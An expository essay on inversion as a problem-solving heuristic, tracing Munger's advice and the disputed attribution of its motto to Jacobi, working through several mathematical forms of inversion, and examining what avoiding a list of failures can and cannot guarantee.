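# Inversion as a problem-solving heuristic: solving a problem by asking how to fail

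## What inversion is and where the advice comes from

Inversion is a rule of thumb for solving problems in which one asks what would produce the opposite of the desired result, rather than how to get that result, and then avoids the answers. A couple planning an outdoor wedding might list what would ruin the day, such as rain with no tent or a caterer who has the wrong date. Most people who know the advice learned it from Charlie Munger (1924–2023), the American investor who was Warren Buffett's partner at Berkshire Hathaway. Munger gave it the motto "invert, always invert", which he credited to Carl Jacobi, a nineteenth-century German mathematician.

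### The speech of 1986

Munger explained the idea in a graduation speech on June 13, 1986, at the Harvard School, a preparatory school in Los Angeles. *Poor Charlie's Almanack*, the collection of his talks that Stripe Press publishes, includes the speech. Of the 20 graduation speeches Munger had heard at the school, the only one he wished had been longer was by the television host Johnny Carson. Carson had said that he could not tell the graduates how to be happy but could tell them, from personal experience, how to guarantee misery. His three prescriptions were to take chemicals to alter mood or perception, to be envious, and to be resentful.

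Munger went through Carson's three and added four of his own. The first three were to be unreliable, to learn everything from one's own experience and as little as possible from that of others, living or dead, and to give up after the first, second or third severe setback in life. The fourth was to ignore a story from Munger's childhood about a rustic who wished he knew where he would die, so that he would never go there. Munger said most people smile at the rustic's ignorance and ignore his basic wisdom. The rustic was using the same method as Carson, who had approached the question of how to create X by studying "how to create non-X".

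Munger's speech is comic, and he pretends to recommend misery almost to the end, but it contains arguments. On drink and drugs, he said that in more than six decades he had never met anyone whose life was worse for having feared and avoided them. Of the four closest friends of his youth, two were long dead, with alcohol a contributing factor, and a third was an alcoholic. Avoiding drink and drugs means giving up very little and can prevent ruin. On reliability, he claimed that being unreliable more than outweighs all of a person's virtues together. If that is true, it deserves attention before any single virtue does. He also observed "how little originality there is in the common disasters of mankind", since drunk drivers, cult recruits and failed businesses mostly repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

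The observation about unoriginal disasters matters most for the method, because a list of ways to fail is useful only if future failures are likely to resemble past ones. Munger supported it, like his other claims in the speech, with examples rather than figures. To show the value of reliability, he described a severely dyslexic college roommate, perhaps the most reliable man he had ever known, who became chief executive of a multibillion-dollar corporation, but he did not count the reliable people who had not succeeded.

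When Munger reviewed the talk in 2006, he wrote that he would not revise a single idea in it. He returned to the rustic in a May 2007 speech to law graduates at the University of Southern California. This time he asked without irony what will really fail in life. His answers included sloth, unreliability, intense ideology, self-pity, and working directly under somebody one does not admire.

### The four steps

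Reduced to a procedure, the advice runs as follows:

1. Name the goal.
2. Negate it, so that the question becomes how to bring about the opposite.
3. List the things that would bring the opposite about.
4. Avoid those things.

In Carson's speech, the goal is a happy life, its negation is misery, and the list has three entries. Carson left the fourth step to his audience. Engineers call an entry on such a list a failure mode, meaning one specific way a plan, part or system can go wrong.

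The second step takes some judgment. Munger's "non-X", taken strictly, means everything that is not X, which mathematicians call the complement of X. The complement of a happy life includes dull lives as well as miserable ones. Carson talked about misery, which is only the worst part of that complement. Someone who avoids all seven prescriptions therefore has some reason to expect not to be miserable, but could still have a dull life.

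The third and fourth steps require knowledge the rustic lacks, which is why people smile at him. He does not know where he will die, and if he did know and stayed away, he would die somewhere else. Munger's other examples avoid the first problem, since everybody knows that drink can ruin people. They only partly avoid the second, because a person who never drinks has removed one real cause of ruin but not the others.

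Commoncog's *Using Inversion*, an essay about careers, adapts the procedure by using the list to screen employers. It keeps the first three steps and narrows the fourth to a choice among job offers. In one example, a friend of the author asked a start-up's head of engineering how often the firm reviewed its staff's performance, then how often it promoted people. The answers were once a year and twice a year. The head of engineering had not thought about how the two fitted together, and the friend concluded that he probably did not want to work there. The essay cautions that a company that fails such a question is almost certainly a bad place to work, but one that passes them all may still be bad in ways that nobody thought to ask about.

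The quotation site QuoteWise also uses the name "inversion" for a looser method, in which one identifies the problem, defines the objective, lists the forces that support change and the forces that impede it, and then strengthens the supporting forces or weakens the impeding ones. This is ordinary planning with some attention to obstacles, since half of the list concerns how to succeed and no step involves negating the goal.

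### Whether Jacobi said it

Munger told the graduates of 1986 that Jacobi "was known for his constant repetition of one phrase". The phrase is "Man muss immer umkehren", German for "one must always invert", or "turn round". Modern writers quote it without citing anything Jacobi wrote. In *Quotations in Context*, a column on the origins of mathematical sayings, Molinsky tried to find a source. The oldest appearance he could find dates from October 1916, 65 years after Jacobi's death. Edward Van Vleck, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin and a past president of the American Mathematical Society, used the phrase in an address for the twenty-fifth anniversary of the University of Chicago.

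In his address *Current Tendencies of Mathematical Research*, which Molinsky quotes at length, Van Vleck discussed how a central problem can steer the development of mathematics, with examples going back to the Greeks and the squaring of the circle. He said that the average investigator has to seize whatever problem comes to hand, but that certain principles help in finding a worthy one. He then brought in Jacobi, who "is said to have inculcated upon his students" the rule of turning things round. Van Vleck explained the rule as "always seek a converse, turn a thought the other end to". (The converse of "if A, then B" is "if B, then A".) His example was Jacobi's theory of elliptic functions, which came from inverting an older problem. In its earliest known form, then, the motto is advice to researchers looking for a topic and has nothing to do with failure.

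"Is said to have" is hearsay, and Molinsky raises the possibility that Jacobi never said it, though he grants that he could not examine all of Jacobi's books, papers and letters. The attribution gets some support from Van Vleck's next paragraph, where he added a second rule, "Man muss immer generalizieren" (one must always generalise), and stated that he was coining it himself. Since he was careful to identify that rule as his own, he had probably heard the first one from somebody else.

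But the later history of the second rule shows that a common attribution is weak evidence. Van Vleck invented the sentence and published it under his own name, yet within twenty years people were crediting it to Jacobi. In 1936 the mathematician Arnold Dresden called it a "principle usually attributed to Jacobi", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Karl Jacobi*. The "umkehren" story was going round by 1916 and suits the way Jacobi worked, but no record of the words from his lifetime has turned up.

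### How the motto reached Munger and spread

Munger is more likely to have met the phrase in Bell's *Men of Mathematics* (1937), a popular book of mathematicians' lives, than in an old mathematical bulletin. It appears in the chapter on Niels Henrik Abel, the Norwegian who worked on elliptic functions at the same time as Jacobi. Bell wrote that when somebody asked Jacobi the secret of his discoveries, he answered, "You must always invert". Bell gave no source, and his version turned Van Vleck's cautious report into a scene with a question and an answer.

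Munger's wording suggests that he got the advice from Bell. Bell advised readers whose problem had become hopelessly involved to "try turning the problem backwards", and Munger said that "many hard problems are best solved only when they are addressed backward". Munger also called Jacobi "the great algebraist", which is an odd label for a man who did so much outside algebra but resembles the title of Bell's chapter on him, "The Great Algorist". Both men also spent time at the California Institute of Technology. Bell joined as a professor in 1926 (National Academy of Sciences, 2024), and Munger studied meteorology there for the army during the Second World War.

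Other evidence points away from Bell. The recommended reading at the end of *Poor Charlie's Almanack* lists 23 books, several of them about scientists, but not Bell's. Bell also has Jacobi make the remark once, in reply to a question, whereas Munger has him repeat it constantly, which is closer to Van Vleck's picture of a teacher drilling his students. Bell is still the most likely source, perhaps at second hand, but the case for him rests on the resemblance between his account and Munger's.

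After Munger, the story became more definite with each retelling. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, states as fact that Jacobi often solved difficult problems by following the motto. It also says Jacobi's thinking inspired Munger's line about not going where he would die, although Munger got that line from a story he was told as a child. The newsletter and podcast Curiosity Chronicle says Jacobi "famously preached" the motto to his students. It also credits him with the insight that hard mathematical problems get easier when one flips them around, which is very nearly Munger's own sentence from 1986. A 2024 tribute to Munger in the magazine Financial History says he learned the mantra from reading Jacobi, but nobody has yet found it in Jacobi's works. Stripe Press advertises the *Almanack* with the motto and the sentence about hard problems combined into one quotation.

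### Three operations under one word

The confusion over the source matters because "invert" has come to have at least three meanings, and a reason to trust one of them is not a reason to trust the others.

Working backwards reverses the direction of reasoning but keeps the goal. A traveller who must catch a train at nine starts from nine o'clock and works out what has to happen just before that, then the step before, until she knows when to set her alarm. Jacobi's method, as Van Vleck and Bell described it, is closest to this. Bell described it as exchanging the thing sought for the thing given, and Jacobi did that with a whole class of functions.

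Carson instead negated the goal. Using Carson's approach, the same traveller asks how she could make sure she misses the train. A dead phone or forgetting to book a taxi would do it, so she charges the phone and books the taxi. Only negating the goal produces a list of things to avoid, and only this is inversion in the sense of the four steps.

The remaining operation is to suppose the opposite of what one wants to prove and show that it leads to an impossibility, which mathematicians call proof by contradiction. A detective who wants to show that a traveller was not on the nine o'clock train supposes that she was, and finds that she would have had to be in two places at once. He concludes that she was not on the train. This differs from asking how to fail, because the detective is not looking for anything to avoid.

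Munger treated all three kinds of reasoning as one technique. The reading notes *Invert, always invert* list "thinking in reverse" among five problem-solving techniques in his talk "Practical Thought About Practical Thought?". QuoteWise reproduces the passage, in which he explained the technique in two or three sentences using the rustic, Jacobi and the Pythagoreans as examples. The rustic wants to avoid an outcome. Jacobi exchanged what was given for what was sought. The Pythagoreans, an ancient Greek school, proved that the square root of two is irrational (no fraction of whole numbers equals it) by supposing the opposite and refuting it.

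Munger's example in the 1986 speech fits none of these. Newton's laws of motion conflicted with Maxwell's laws of electromagnetism. In Munger's telling, almost everyone was trying to revise Maxwell's laws to suit Newton's, but Einstein "made a 180-degree turn", revised Newton's to suit Maxwell's, and so discovered special relativity. Einstein still had the same goal as everyone else, a consistent physics. He changed which theory he held fixed, rather than asking what would make physics inconsistent or supposing something in order to refute it. That is a good habit when two beliefs clash, but it doesn't require listing ways to fail. Munger also counted Darwin's attention to unwelcome evidence as inversion, calling it "a backward twist".

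Bell had broadened the word's meaning in much the same way. One of his examples is Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, who replaced the assumption that drinking makes people depraved with the assumption that inherited depravity makes people drink. Swapping cause and effect like this produces a second hypothesis, which may be as false as the first, and choosing between them requires data.

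These differences limit how much support the advice can draw from mathematics. In the 2007 speech, Munger said that people who have mastered algebra know how often inversion solves problems that are otherwise hard to solve, and that the same holds "in life, just as in algebra". A proof by contradiction settles its question for good, but a list of ways to be miserable has no such guarantee, and the success of the proofs doesn't give it one. In 1986 Munger explained inversion by saying it lay "in the nature of things", which, as Commoncog points out, sidestepped the question of why it works. In 2007 he added a few words about how complex systems and mental constructs behave, but did not develop them.

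He conceded in the same speech that asking how to help a country and asking how to hurt it may "seem logically the same thing". If they are the same, the backward question has no logical advantage. Any advantage would have to come from the people who ask it, who may find one question easier to answer than the other, or from the kind of problem, if some problems have only a few, well-known ways to fail.

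## Inversion in mathematics

Munger claimed that inversion works "in life, just as in algebra". Mathematicians invert problems in at least four ways. They invert functions, work backwards from a result, suppose the opposite of what they want to prove, and count the cases they are not interested in. All four methods are sound, but each inverts something different and has different limits.

### Inverting a function

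A tide table gives the depth of water at each time of day. A sailor who knows the depth and wants the time can read the table in reverse, which means using the inverse function. This can give several answers, because the water passes the same depth several times a day. Many functions are simpler to work with in one direction than in the other. Jacobi's reputation rests largely on a case in which mathematicians had worked in the harder direction for more than a century.

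The circle shows the idea in its simplest form. Take a circle of radius 1 and measure along it from a point at height zero. The arc that climbs to height x has length

u = ∫₀ˣ dt/√(1−t²)

where the integral adds up the tiny pieces of arc between height 0 and height x. For x = ½ the length is π/6, or about 0.52. But a point that keeps moving round the circle is at height ½ again after a distance of 5π/6, and twice more on every further lap, so one height goes with infinitely many lengths. The inverse function, x = sin u, has no such trouble. Every length ends at one point, which has one height, so the sine is single-valued. The heights repeat after each full lap of 2π, so it is also periodic. And it has a simple addition formula, sin(u+v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v, which gives the height for a combined length from the sines and cosines of its two parts.

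Now put one more factor under the square root:

u = ∫₀ˣ dt/√((1−t²)(1−k²t²))

Here k is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is an elliptic integral, one of a family that came up when people tried to find the length of an ellipse or the period of a pendulum. According to MacTutor's *Elliptic functions and integrals*, the study of the family began with John Wallis in 1655, and in 1694 Jacob Bernoulli correctly conjectured that one of its members could not be expressed in terms of known functions. Leonhard Euler and Adrien-Marie Legendre later studied these integrals in detail, Legendre for some forty years, but according to Kyoto University's *Elliptic Functions*, they did not consider the inverse functions.

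The inverse of this integral, which mathematicians now write x = sn u, behaves like a sine with something added. It is single-valued, and it repeats in two independent directions:

sn(u + 4K) = sn u and sn(u + 2iK′) = sn u

K is the integral from 0 to 1, K′ is the same integral with k² replaced by 1 − k², and i is the square root of −1. Numbers that involve i fill a plane, with ordinary numbers running across and multiples of i running up. The sine repeats only across the plane, whereas sn repeats both across and up, like tiles. When k² = ½, K and K′ are both about 1.854, so each tile is about 7.42 wide (4K) and 3.71 high (2K′). As k shrinks towards 0, the width approaches 2π and the height grows without limit, so sn becomes the ordinary sine, which has a single period.

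The second period appears only when the variable can be complex. Abel found it with a substitution, which *The Origins of Complex Geometry in the 19th Century* (2015) sets out in full. He wrote the integral with two constants, as ∫ dt/√((1−c²t²)(1+e²t²)), and replaced t by i times another variable. The result was i times an integral of the same form, with c and e exchanged. The inverse function therefore behaves along the imaginary axis much as it does along the real one. Abel then used an addition formula, similar to the sine's but longer, to extend the function to the whole complex plane, which showed that it has two periods.

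Gauss had the idea before Abel, who was the first to publish it. Carl Friedrich Gauss kept a private notebook from 1796, and *Looking backward* (2017) describes entries in it on the inverse of ∫ dx/√(1−x⁴), which gives the arc length of a figure-of-eight curve called the lemniscate. According to lecture notes from Linköping University, he had recognised by 1800 that this inverse has two periods, but he published none of this work. When Jacobi told Legendre that Gauss had reached some of Jacobi's own results by 1808, Legendre called the claim an "excess of impudence". The notebook, which was published long after all of them had died, confirmed that Gauss was right.

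Abel had the idea of inverting elliptic integrals in 1823 and published it in 1827. Jacobi published a theorem on elliptic integrals in 1827 without a proof, then a proof that used inversion and the two periods of the inverse functions, and in 1829 a book on these functions. Historians differ on how much he owed to Abel. Cambridge University Press, which has reissued the book, says the two men reached the inverse functions independently. *The early historical roots of Lee-Yang theorem* (2014) calls Jacobi's independence "not quite so clear", on the grounds that he was only approaching the idea when Abel's paper spurred him on. Jacobi praised Abel's researches in a letter to Legendre of January 1828, so he had read them by then, but the letter does not show what he knew when he wrote his own proof.

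On either account, the story gives the motto little support. Molinsky quotes Van Vleck's example, that Jacobi got his theory by "turning the elliptic integral inside out". Gauss had inverted the integral before Jacobi was born. The step shows the value of inverting functions, but it is not evidence that a habit peculiar to Jacobi produced it.

Abel's inversion also relied on earlier work. He proved his addition formula by taking the right-hand side as given and checking that it behaved correctly, and he knew what to write there because Euler and Legendre had spent decades studying the integrals themselves. In the same paper, he also met a case where going backwards was harder. Given the values of his functions at α, he could easily find their values at any whole multiple mα, but to get from mα back to α, he had to solve an equation of degree m². Undoing a multiplication by 3, for example,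 leads to an equation of the ninth degree.

The technique is also limited because a function has an inverse only where different inputs give different outputs. Squaring, for example, gives 9 for both 3 and −3. Mathematicians often have to restrict or extend a function before they can invert it. Extending elliptic integrals to the complex plane was enough, but this is not enough when the polynomial under the square root has degree five or six rather than three or four. The inverse of a single such integral would need four independent periods, and a nonconstant, well-behaved, single-valued function of one variable can have at most two. Jacobi proposed inverting several integrals together as a system but did not solve that problem in general. Bernhard Riemann gave a general solution in 1857.

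### Working backwards

Greek geometers worked backwards long before Jacobi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analysis* quotes the classic description, which Pappus of Alexandria wrote around 300 AD. In what Pappus called analysis, the geometer supposes that the thing sought is already done, asks what it would result from, and repeats the question for each answer until he reaches something he already knows. Pappus described this as "a solution backwards". In synthesis, the geometer follows the same chain forwards, from what he knows to what he wanted, and this counts as the proof.

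The method also applies outside geometry. Some six centuries before Pappus, Aristotle compared it to how people decide what to do. They start from what they want and reason back to something they know how to do.

A well-known modern example comes from the entry "Working backwards" in *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Pólya's guide to problem solving. The puzzle is to bring exactly 6 quarts of water from a river using only two pails, one holding 4 quarts and the other 9. Most people start filling and pouring in the hope of ending up with 6. The blog post *Pouring water into cups* discusses a similar puzzle and suggests first asking what the unknown is. The unknown is the process that leads to 6 quarts, since the solver already knows the final state.

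So suppose that the large pail holds 6 quarts. How could that have happened? If the large pail had been full, someone would have had to pour out exactly 3 quarts, and the small pail has room for exactly 3 if it already holds 1. The problem has become how to get 1 quart into the small pail. One quart is what remains of 9 after taking away 4 twice, and anybody with a full large pail and an empty small one can do that. The chain has now reached something known, and turning it round gives the solution:

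| Move | 9-quart pail | 4-quart pail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 0 |
| Pour from large to small | 5 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 5 | 0 |
| Pour from large to small | 1 | 4 |
| Empty the small pail | 1 | 0 |
| Pour from large to small | 0 | 1 |
| Fill the large pail | 9 | 1 |
| Top up the small pail | 6 | 4 |

Working backward helps here because few moves can produce the final state. Every move leaves at least one pail full or empty, so the solver must finish by either pouring 3 quarts out of the full large pail or adding a full small pail to 2 quarts already in the large one. A solver who starts at the river with empty pails has no comparable hint about which amounts to aim for.

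The puzzle can also be solved without working backwards. Someone can make the same eight moves as in the table without thinking about the goal, by filling the large pail whenever it is empty, pouring from it into the small one, and emptying the small one whenever it is full. Working backwards saves effort when few routes lead into the goal and many lead out of the start, and working forwards saves effort when the reverse is true.

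The main weakness of working backward from a conclusion is that the steps may not be reversible. Even if Q follows from P, P need not follow from Q. Suppose somebody tries to prove that 1 = −1 by assuming it and squaring both sides. He gets 1 = 1, which is true, but he has proved nothing because 1 = −1 does not follow from 1 = 1. The same problem arises when solving √x = x − 2 by squaring. This gives x² − 5x + 4 = 0, whose solutions are 1 and 4, but only 4 satisfies the original equation.

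Scholars have long argued over whether Pappus made this mistake. In the passage above, he has the geometer look for what the desired result would follow from, and a chain built that way automatically works forwards. Elsewhere he has the geometer pass from the thing sought through its *akolouthôn*, a Greek word that some translators render as "consequences". On that reading, his method has the same flaw as the proof that 1 = −1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Conceptions of Analysis* gives two replies. Jaakko Hintikka and Unto Remes argued in 1974 that the word means something looser, "things that go together". Others accept "consequences" and answer that Pappus also required synthesis because running the chain forwards exposes any step that does not reverse. On both readings, a backward chain is a way to find a proof, but it is a proof only if every step also works forwards.

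Pappus noticed that the geometer does not always need to retrace his steps. If his chain of deductions ends in something false, his starting assumption is false too.

### Supposing the opposite

Proof by contradiction, in which one supposes the opposite of a claim and looks for an impossibility, deliberately uses Pappus's exception. A historical account of Greek mathematics on the website Ellopos classes it as "a variety of analysis".

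Munger cited the proof that √2 is irrational as a case of thinking in reverse. The proof starts by assuming that √2 equals a fraction of whole numbers, written in lowest terms as a/b, so that a and b have no common factor.

1. Squaring gives a²/b² = 2, so a² = 2b², which makes a² even.
2. An odd number times itself is odd, so a must be even. Write it as a = 2c.
3. Then 4c² = 2b², so b² = 2c², which makes b² even, and therefore b as well.
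4. So a and b are both even and share the factor 2, although they have no common factor.

That is impossible, so no such fraction exists.

Proof by contradiction starts from the negation of a claim, which is easier to work with than the claim itself. The claim that √2 is irrational covers infinitely many fractions, and nobody can test them all. Assuming that √2 is rational gives one particular fraction and an equation it must satisfy. Teachers recommend the technique to students who are stuck, as Old Dominion University's *Problem Solving* does, because it gives them something extra to reason from.

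Seeing where the argument fails for √4 is also useful. It must fail there because √4 equals 2, which is rational. Setting √4 = a/b gives a² = 4b², so a is even and a = 2c as before, but the equation now reduces to c² = b². This does not force b to be even, so there is no contradiction.

Proof by contradiction can make errors harder to catch. In a direct proof, every line is true, so the author can test a doubtful line on an example. She cannot do this in a proof by contradiction, where the lines after the first may well be false because they rest on a false supposition. A slip in the algebra can also produce an impossibility, which she may mistake for the contradiction she was looking for.

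In a proof by contradiction, a strange conclusion is not enough to refute the assumption. In 1733 the Italian priest Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines by assuming it was false. He derived a long series of odd results and finally rejected them as repugnant to the nature of the straight line, though they contained no contradiction. He had worked out some of the first theorems of non-Euclidean geometry, which is as consistent as Euclid's.

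A successful proof may also establish less than one would like. The proof above shows that √2 is not a fraction, but it does not help calculate its value, which is about 1.414.

### Counting the complement

In a group of 23 people, the probability that at least two share a birthday is slightly more than one half, assuming 365 equally likely days and no twins. The easy way to calculate this is to find the probability that all 23 birthdays are different and subtract it from 1.

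Imagine the 23 people entering a room one at a time. The first can have any birthday. For there to be no match, the second must avoid one day, which has a probability of 364/365. The third must avoid two days, and so on to the twenty-third, who must avoid 22. Multiplying these together gives the chance that nobody matches:

(365/365) × (364/365) × (363/365) × … × (343/365) ≈ 0.493

Either there is a match or there is not, so the chance of a match is 1 − 0.493, or about 0.507.

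The direct route is much longer, because "at least two people share a birthday" covers many cases. There might be one pair, two pairs, or three people born on one day and a pair on another. Grouping 23 people by birthday can produce 1,255 different patterns of group sizes. In one of these, everybody has a different birthday. The other 1,254 all contain a match, and each has its own probability. The most likely is one pair and 21 people who match nobody, at about 0.363, and the remaining 1,253 together come to about 0.144. Adding all 1,254 probabilities gives the same 0.507.

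The group contains 253 pairs, each with a 1 in 365 chance of matching. Adding these chances gives 253/365, or about 0.69, which is too high because the sum counts a group with several matching pairs once for each pair. The product avoids this double counting because it gives the chance of no match, which requires each person added to have a different birthday from everyone already in the group.

The method works because an event and its complement never overlap and together cover every possible outcome. Their probabilities therefore add up to 1, and subtracting one from 1 gives the other. This is always valid, but it is useful only when the complement is easier to count than the event, which is often not the case.

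A slight change to the question can remove this advantage. The probability that all 23 people were born on the same day is (1/365)²², since everyone after the first must match the first. Calculating it through the complement would mean adding up the probabilities of the other 1,254 patterns. For the chance that at least three people share a birthday, the complement is still easier to calculate, but it includes every arrangement with no more than two people to a day. Such an arrangement can have from zero to eleven pairs, and each of those twelve cases needs its own calculation.

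### From mathematics to the advice

Of the mathematical forms of inversion, only counting the complement resembles listing ways to fail. Inverting a function does not involve considering failure, and neither does working backwards from a goal such as measuring out 6 quarts of water. A proof by contradiction supposes something impossible, whereas someone listing ways to fail considers things that can happen, such as ruining a marriage.

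In both the birthday problem and Munger's method, one divides the outcomes into two parts and studies the part one did not ask about. In the birthday problem, the division is exact, and one rule (avoid the days already taken) covers every outcome without a match, so nobody has to list the ways in which 23 people can fail to match. The calculation can also be checked, because the probabilities of all 1,255 patterns must add up to 1, and forgetting a pattern would leave the total short by that pattern's probability. A list of ways to be miserable has neither advantage, since the boundary between a happy life and an unhappy one is vague, no rule generates all the entries, and there is no total to check for missing entries.

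The mathematical successes are also a selected group, because mathematicians try a problem in both directions and textbooks record the one that turned out easier. Abel's equations of degree m² and the 23 people born on one day show that inverting can also make a problem harder. The examples therefore support trying inversion, but not always using it, and they are not evidence about how lives, plans or machines go wrong.

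## What a list of failures can and cannot establish

In his 2007 speech to law graduates, which Stripe Press publishes, Munger used inversion to think about how to help India. He said that someone who wants to do so should consider asking "How can I hurt India?", find out what would do the worst damage, and then try to avoid it.

Asking how to help India is not logically the same as asking how to hurt it, though Munger conceded that the two may seem so. A retired teacher in Ohio who has never thought about India has avoided every way of hurting it without helping it at all. Avoiding failure amounts to success only under certain conditions.

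### Three conditions

Suppose that every possible outcome is either a success or a failure, so that failure, F, is the complement of success. Suppose also that F is made up of n failure modes:

F = F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

The symbol ∪ means "or", so an outcome belongs to F if it belongs to F₁, F₂ or any of the others. An outcome that belongs to none of them is outside F. Everything outside F is a success, so avoiding every failure mode is the same as succeeding.

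When avoiding every failure on a list guarantees success, inversion only restates the goal. Suppose a candidate must pass three papers to pass an examination. The rules define success, so a list of the three papers the candidate could fail is certain to be complete. But the list doesn't help the candidate, because "do not fail the algebra paper" and "pass the algebra paper" are the same instruction.

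Avoiding every failure on a list guarantees success only if success is exactly the absence of failure, the list is complete, and someone can obey all its prohibitions at once. In practice, any of these conditions may fail.

In the India example, avoiding harm doesn't guarantee helping, because some projects do neither. Imagine a donor choosing among ten projects, of which three would help India, two would hurt it and five would make no difference. Asking how to hurt India removes two. If the donor then picks at random from the other eight, the chance of helping is 3 in 8, up from 3 in 10. Asking what would fail to help India would also remove the five useless projects, but to recognise those she must already know what helps. Munger's question is easier because it covers only some kinds of failure, and for the same reason, avoiding its answers doesn't guarantee success.

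A story Munger told in the same speech illustrates the danger of leaving one failure off the list. Some Scandinavian canoeists, he said, had got through all the rapids of Scandinavia and went on to tackle the big whirlpools of northwest America, where "the death rate was 100 percent". He gave no names or dates and meant the story as a warning against intense ideology. But a canoeist who avoided every mistake he had learned about on the rapids would still have drowned in the whirlpools. Experiments, described later, have measured how much people leave out of such lists.

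Bans can also conflict. Munger told the graduates to avoid perverse incentives, and gave the example of law firms that set high quotas of billable hours. He said he could not have lived under a quota of 2,400 hours a year and had no solution for graduates who would face one. A graduate with debts must also avoid being out of work. If every firm that offers her a job sets such a quota, she cannot obey both bans. Some conflicts appear only when three bans combine. A builder can often avoid any two of finishing late, going over budget and doing shoddy work, but not all three. A list that rules out every option still shows that the goal has to change, but it does not supply a plan.

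### How many plans survive

Avoiding every listed failure may still leave many plans. Suppose someone starts with 1,000 plans and checks each against five failure modes, and each check passes 80% of plans. If the checks are independent, meaning that passing one makes a plan neither more nor less likely to pass another, about 328 plans remain (1,000 × 0.8⁵). The checks provide no way to rank those 328. Three independent checks that each pass only 10% of plans, however, would leave one (1,000 × 0.1³).

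| Share of plans that each screen passes | Left after 3 screens | Left after 5 screens | Screens needed to get down to about one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 512 | 328 | 31 |
| 50% | 125 | 31 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.01 | 3 |

The length of a list of failures matters less than how much each entry excludes. Munger's ban on drink and drugs, for example, may well prevent ruin, but it excludes almost no careers.

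These figures are averages. If each plan's result is independent of the others', three screens that each pass 10% of 1,000 plans leave no plan about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. The assumption that the screens are independent matters even more. If five screens that each pass 80% all reject the same 200 plans, 800 remain, but if each rejects a different 200, none remain. Drunkenness, drunk driving and hangovers, listed as three ways to ruin a life, overlap enough to act more like one screen than three.

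Elimination works best when the possibilities are few and known in advance. Each empty square in a sudoku takes one of nine digits, so a player who rules out eight has found the answer. The rules guarantee that exactly one of the nine digits is right, but nobody can guarantee the same about a list of ways to help India.

Whether 328 surviving plans are too many depends on the goal. Catching a train is a threshold goal, one that a person either meets or does not. If the list of failures is exact and complete, all 328 plans meet the goal, so there is no need to rank them.

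Someone who wants the best of the 1,000 plans still has to compare the survivors on their merits. If the best plan passed the screens, her chance of picking it at random has risen only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 328. She could call every plan except the best a failure, but then she would have to find the best plan before she could finish the list of failures.

Munger switched from inversion to direct advice when he discussed "the very highest reaches of human achievement". His example was John Wooden, the basketball coach at the University of California, Los Angeles, who gave almost all the playing time to his top seven players, used the bottom five as practice partners, and won more games than before. Few people would call it a failure to let all twelve play, so a list of ways to lose would probably not have led Wooden to this strategy.

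A person can turn a maximizing goal into a threshold goal by deciding what is good enough, such as a return of 5% a year instead of the highest return available. She can then find an acceptable option by elimination alone, though she may miss a better one.

### The case for negative knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper supplied the strongest argument that knowing what fails is worth more than knowing what succeeds. He pointed out in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that no set of particular observations can prove a general statement, but a single one can contradict it. However many white swans people see, the next may be black, and one black swan shows that not all swans are white. Logicians call this form of reasoning modus tollens: if the theory is true, a certain thing will happen; it does not happen; so the theory is false. Similarly, one failure proves that a method does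 not always work, while even a thousand successes do not prove that it does.

Popper also answered the complaint that negative statements carry little information, writing of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" prohibits nothing and is useless as a forecast, whereas "It will rain here tomorrow" prohibits a dry day. Similarly, a screen that nearly every plan passes is much less informative than one that excludes nine plans in ten. But in another chapter, reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper noted that a theory makes assertions only about what it prohibits and does not assert that anything it permits is true. Likewise, a plan's absence from a list of failures is not evidence that it works unless the list is complete.

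The advantage of refutation also depends on the kind of statement. Unlike "all swans are white", the statement "unicorns exist", an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, is easier to prove than to refute. One unicorn would prove it, but failing to find unicorns in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. A person with a goal usually wants to know whether something exists, such as a plan that would help India. Finding one that works answers the question, but a hundred failed plans do not prove that no plan would work.

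Popper's argument also applies to the claim that the list includes every way of failing, because that claim is a general statement. One new kind of failure refutes it, and no number of successes can prove it.

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, applied similar reasoning to everyday life in his book *Antifragile*. Farnam Street's *A Wonderfully Simple Heuristic to Recognize Charlatans* quotes him and connects his view with Munger's. Taleb calls the approach "via negativa", the negative way, after a theological tradition of listing what God is not. He argues that people know far more about what is wrong than what is right, and that such knowledge is more robust because one observation can disprove a statement "while millions can hardly confirm it". His examples include chess grandmasters, who usually win by not losing, and people who become rich by not going bust.

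Avoiding failure doesn't guarantee success in either example. Winning a chess game requires not losing it, but a player who never loses may still never win, because games can end in a draw. Similarly, a person who never goes bust may be poor all his life. The article also repeats a story in which Michelangelo says he carved his David by removing everything that was not David. A sculptor can follow that advice only if he already knows what David should look like.

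Darwin's habit of attending to contrary evidence has a different justification. Munger told the graduates that Darwin paid special attention to evidence against what he "believed and loved". In *The autobiography of Charles Darwin*, Darwin (1958) called it a golden rule to write down at once any fact, observation or thought that opposed his general results, because he had found that he forgot these more easily than favourable ones. He credited this habit for critics raising very few objections that he had not already noticed and tried to answer.

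On this account, the benefit comes from correcting a lopsided memory rather than from any special logical power of negative evidence. Munger had a similar rule of holding no opinion unless he could state the case against it better than his opponents could. When Darwin met a contrary fact, he recorded it and looked for an answer instead of abandoning his theory. This raises the problem of telling a good answer from an excuse.

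### Finding what went wrong

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher writing in the early twentieth century, argued that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis on its own. One of the examples that Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, discussed was Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with other assumptions, such as how transparent materials attract and repel the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. François Arago proposed a test, and Léon Foucault, who carried it out, found that light travels more slowly in water. Since the prediction had come from the projectile hypothesis H together with assumptions A₁ to Aₖ, the result refuted only the combination:

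not (H and A₁ and … and Aₖ)

At least one of these statements is false, but the experiment does not show which. Duhem thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer what is wrong from symptoms, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each piece.

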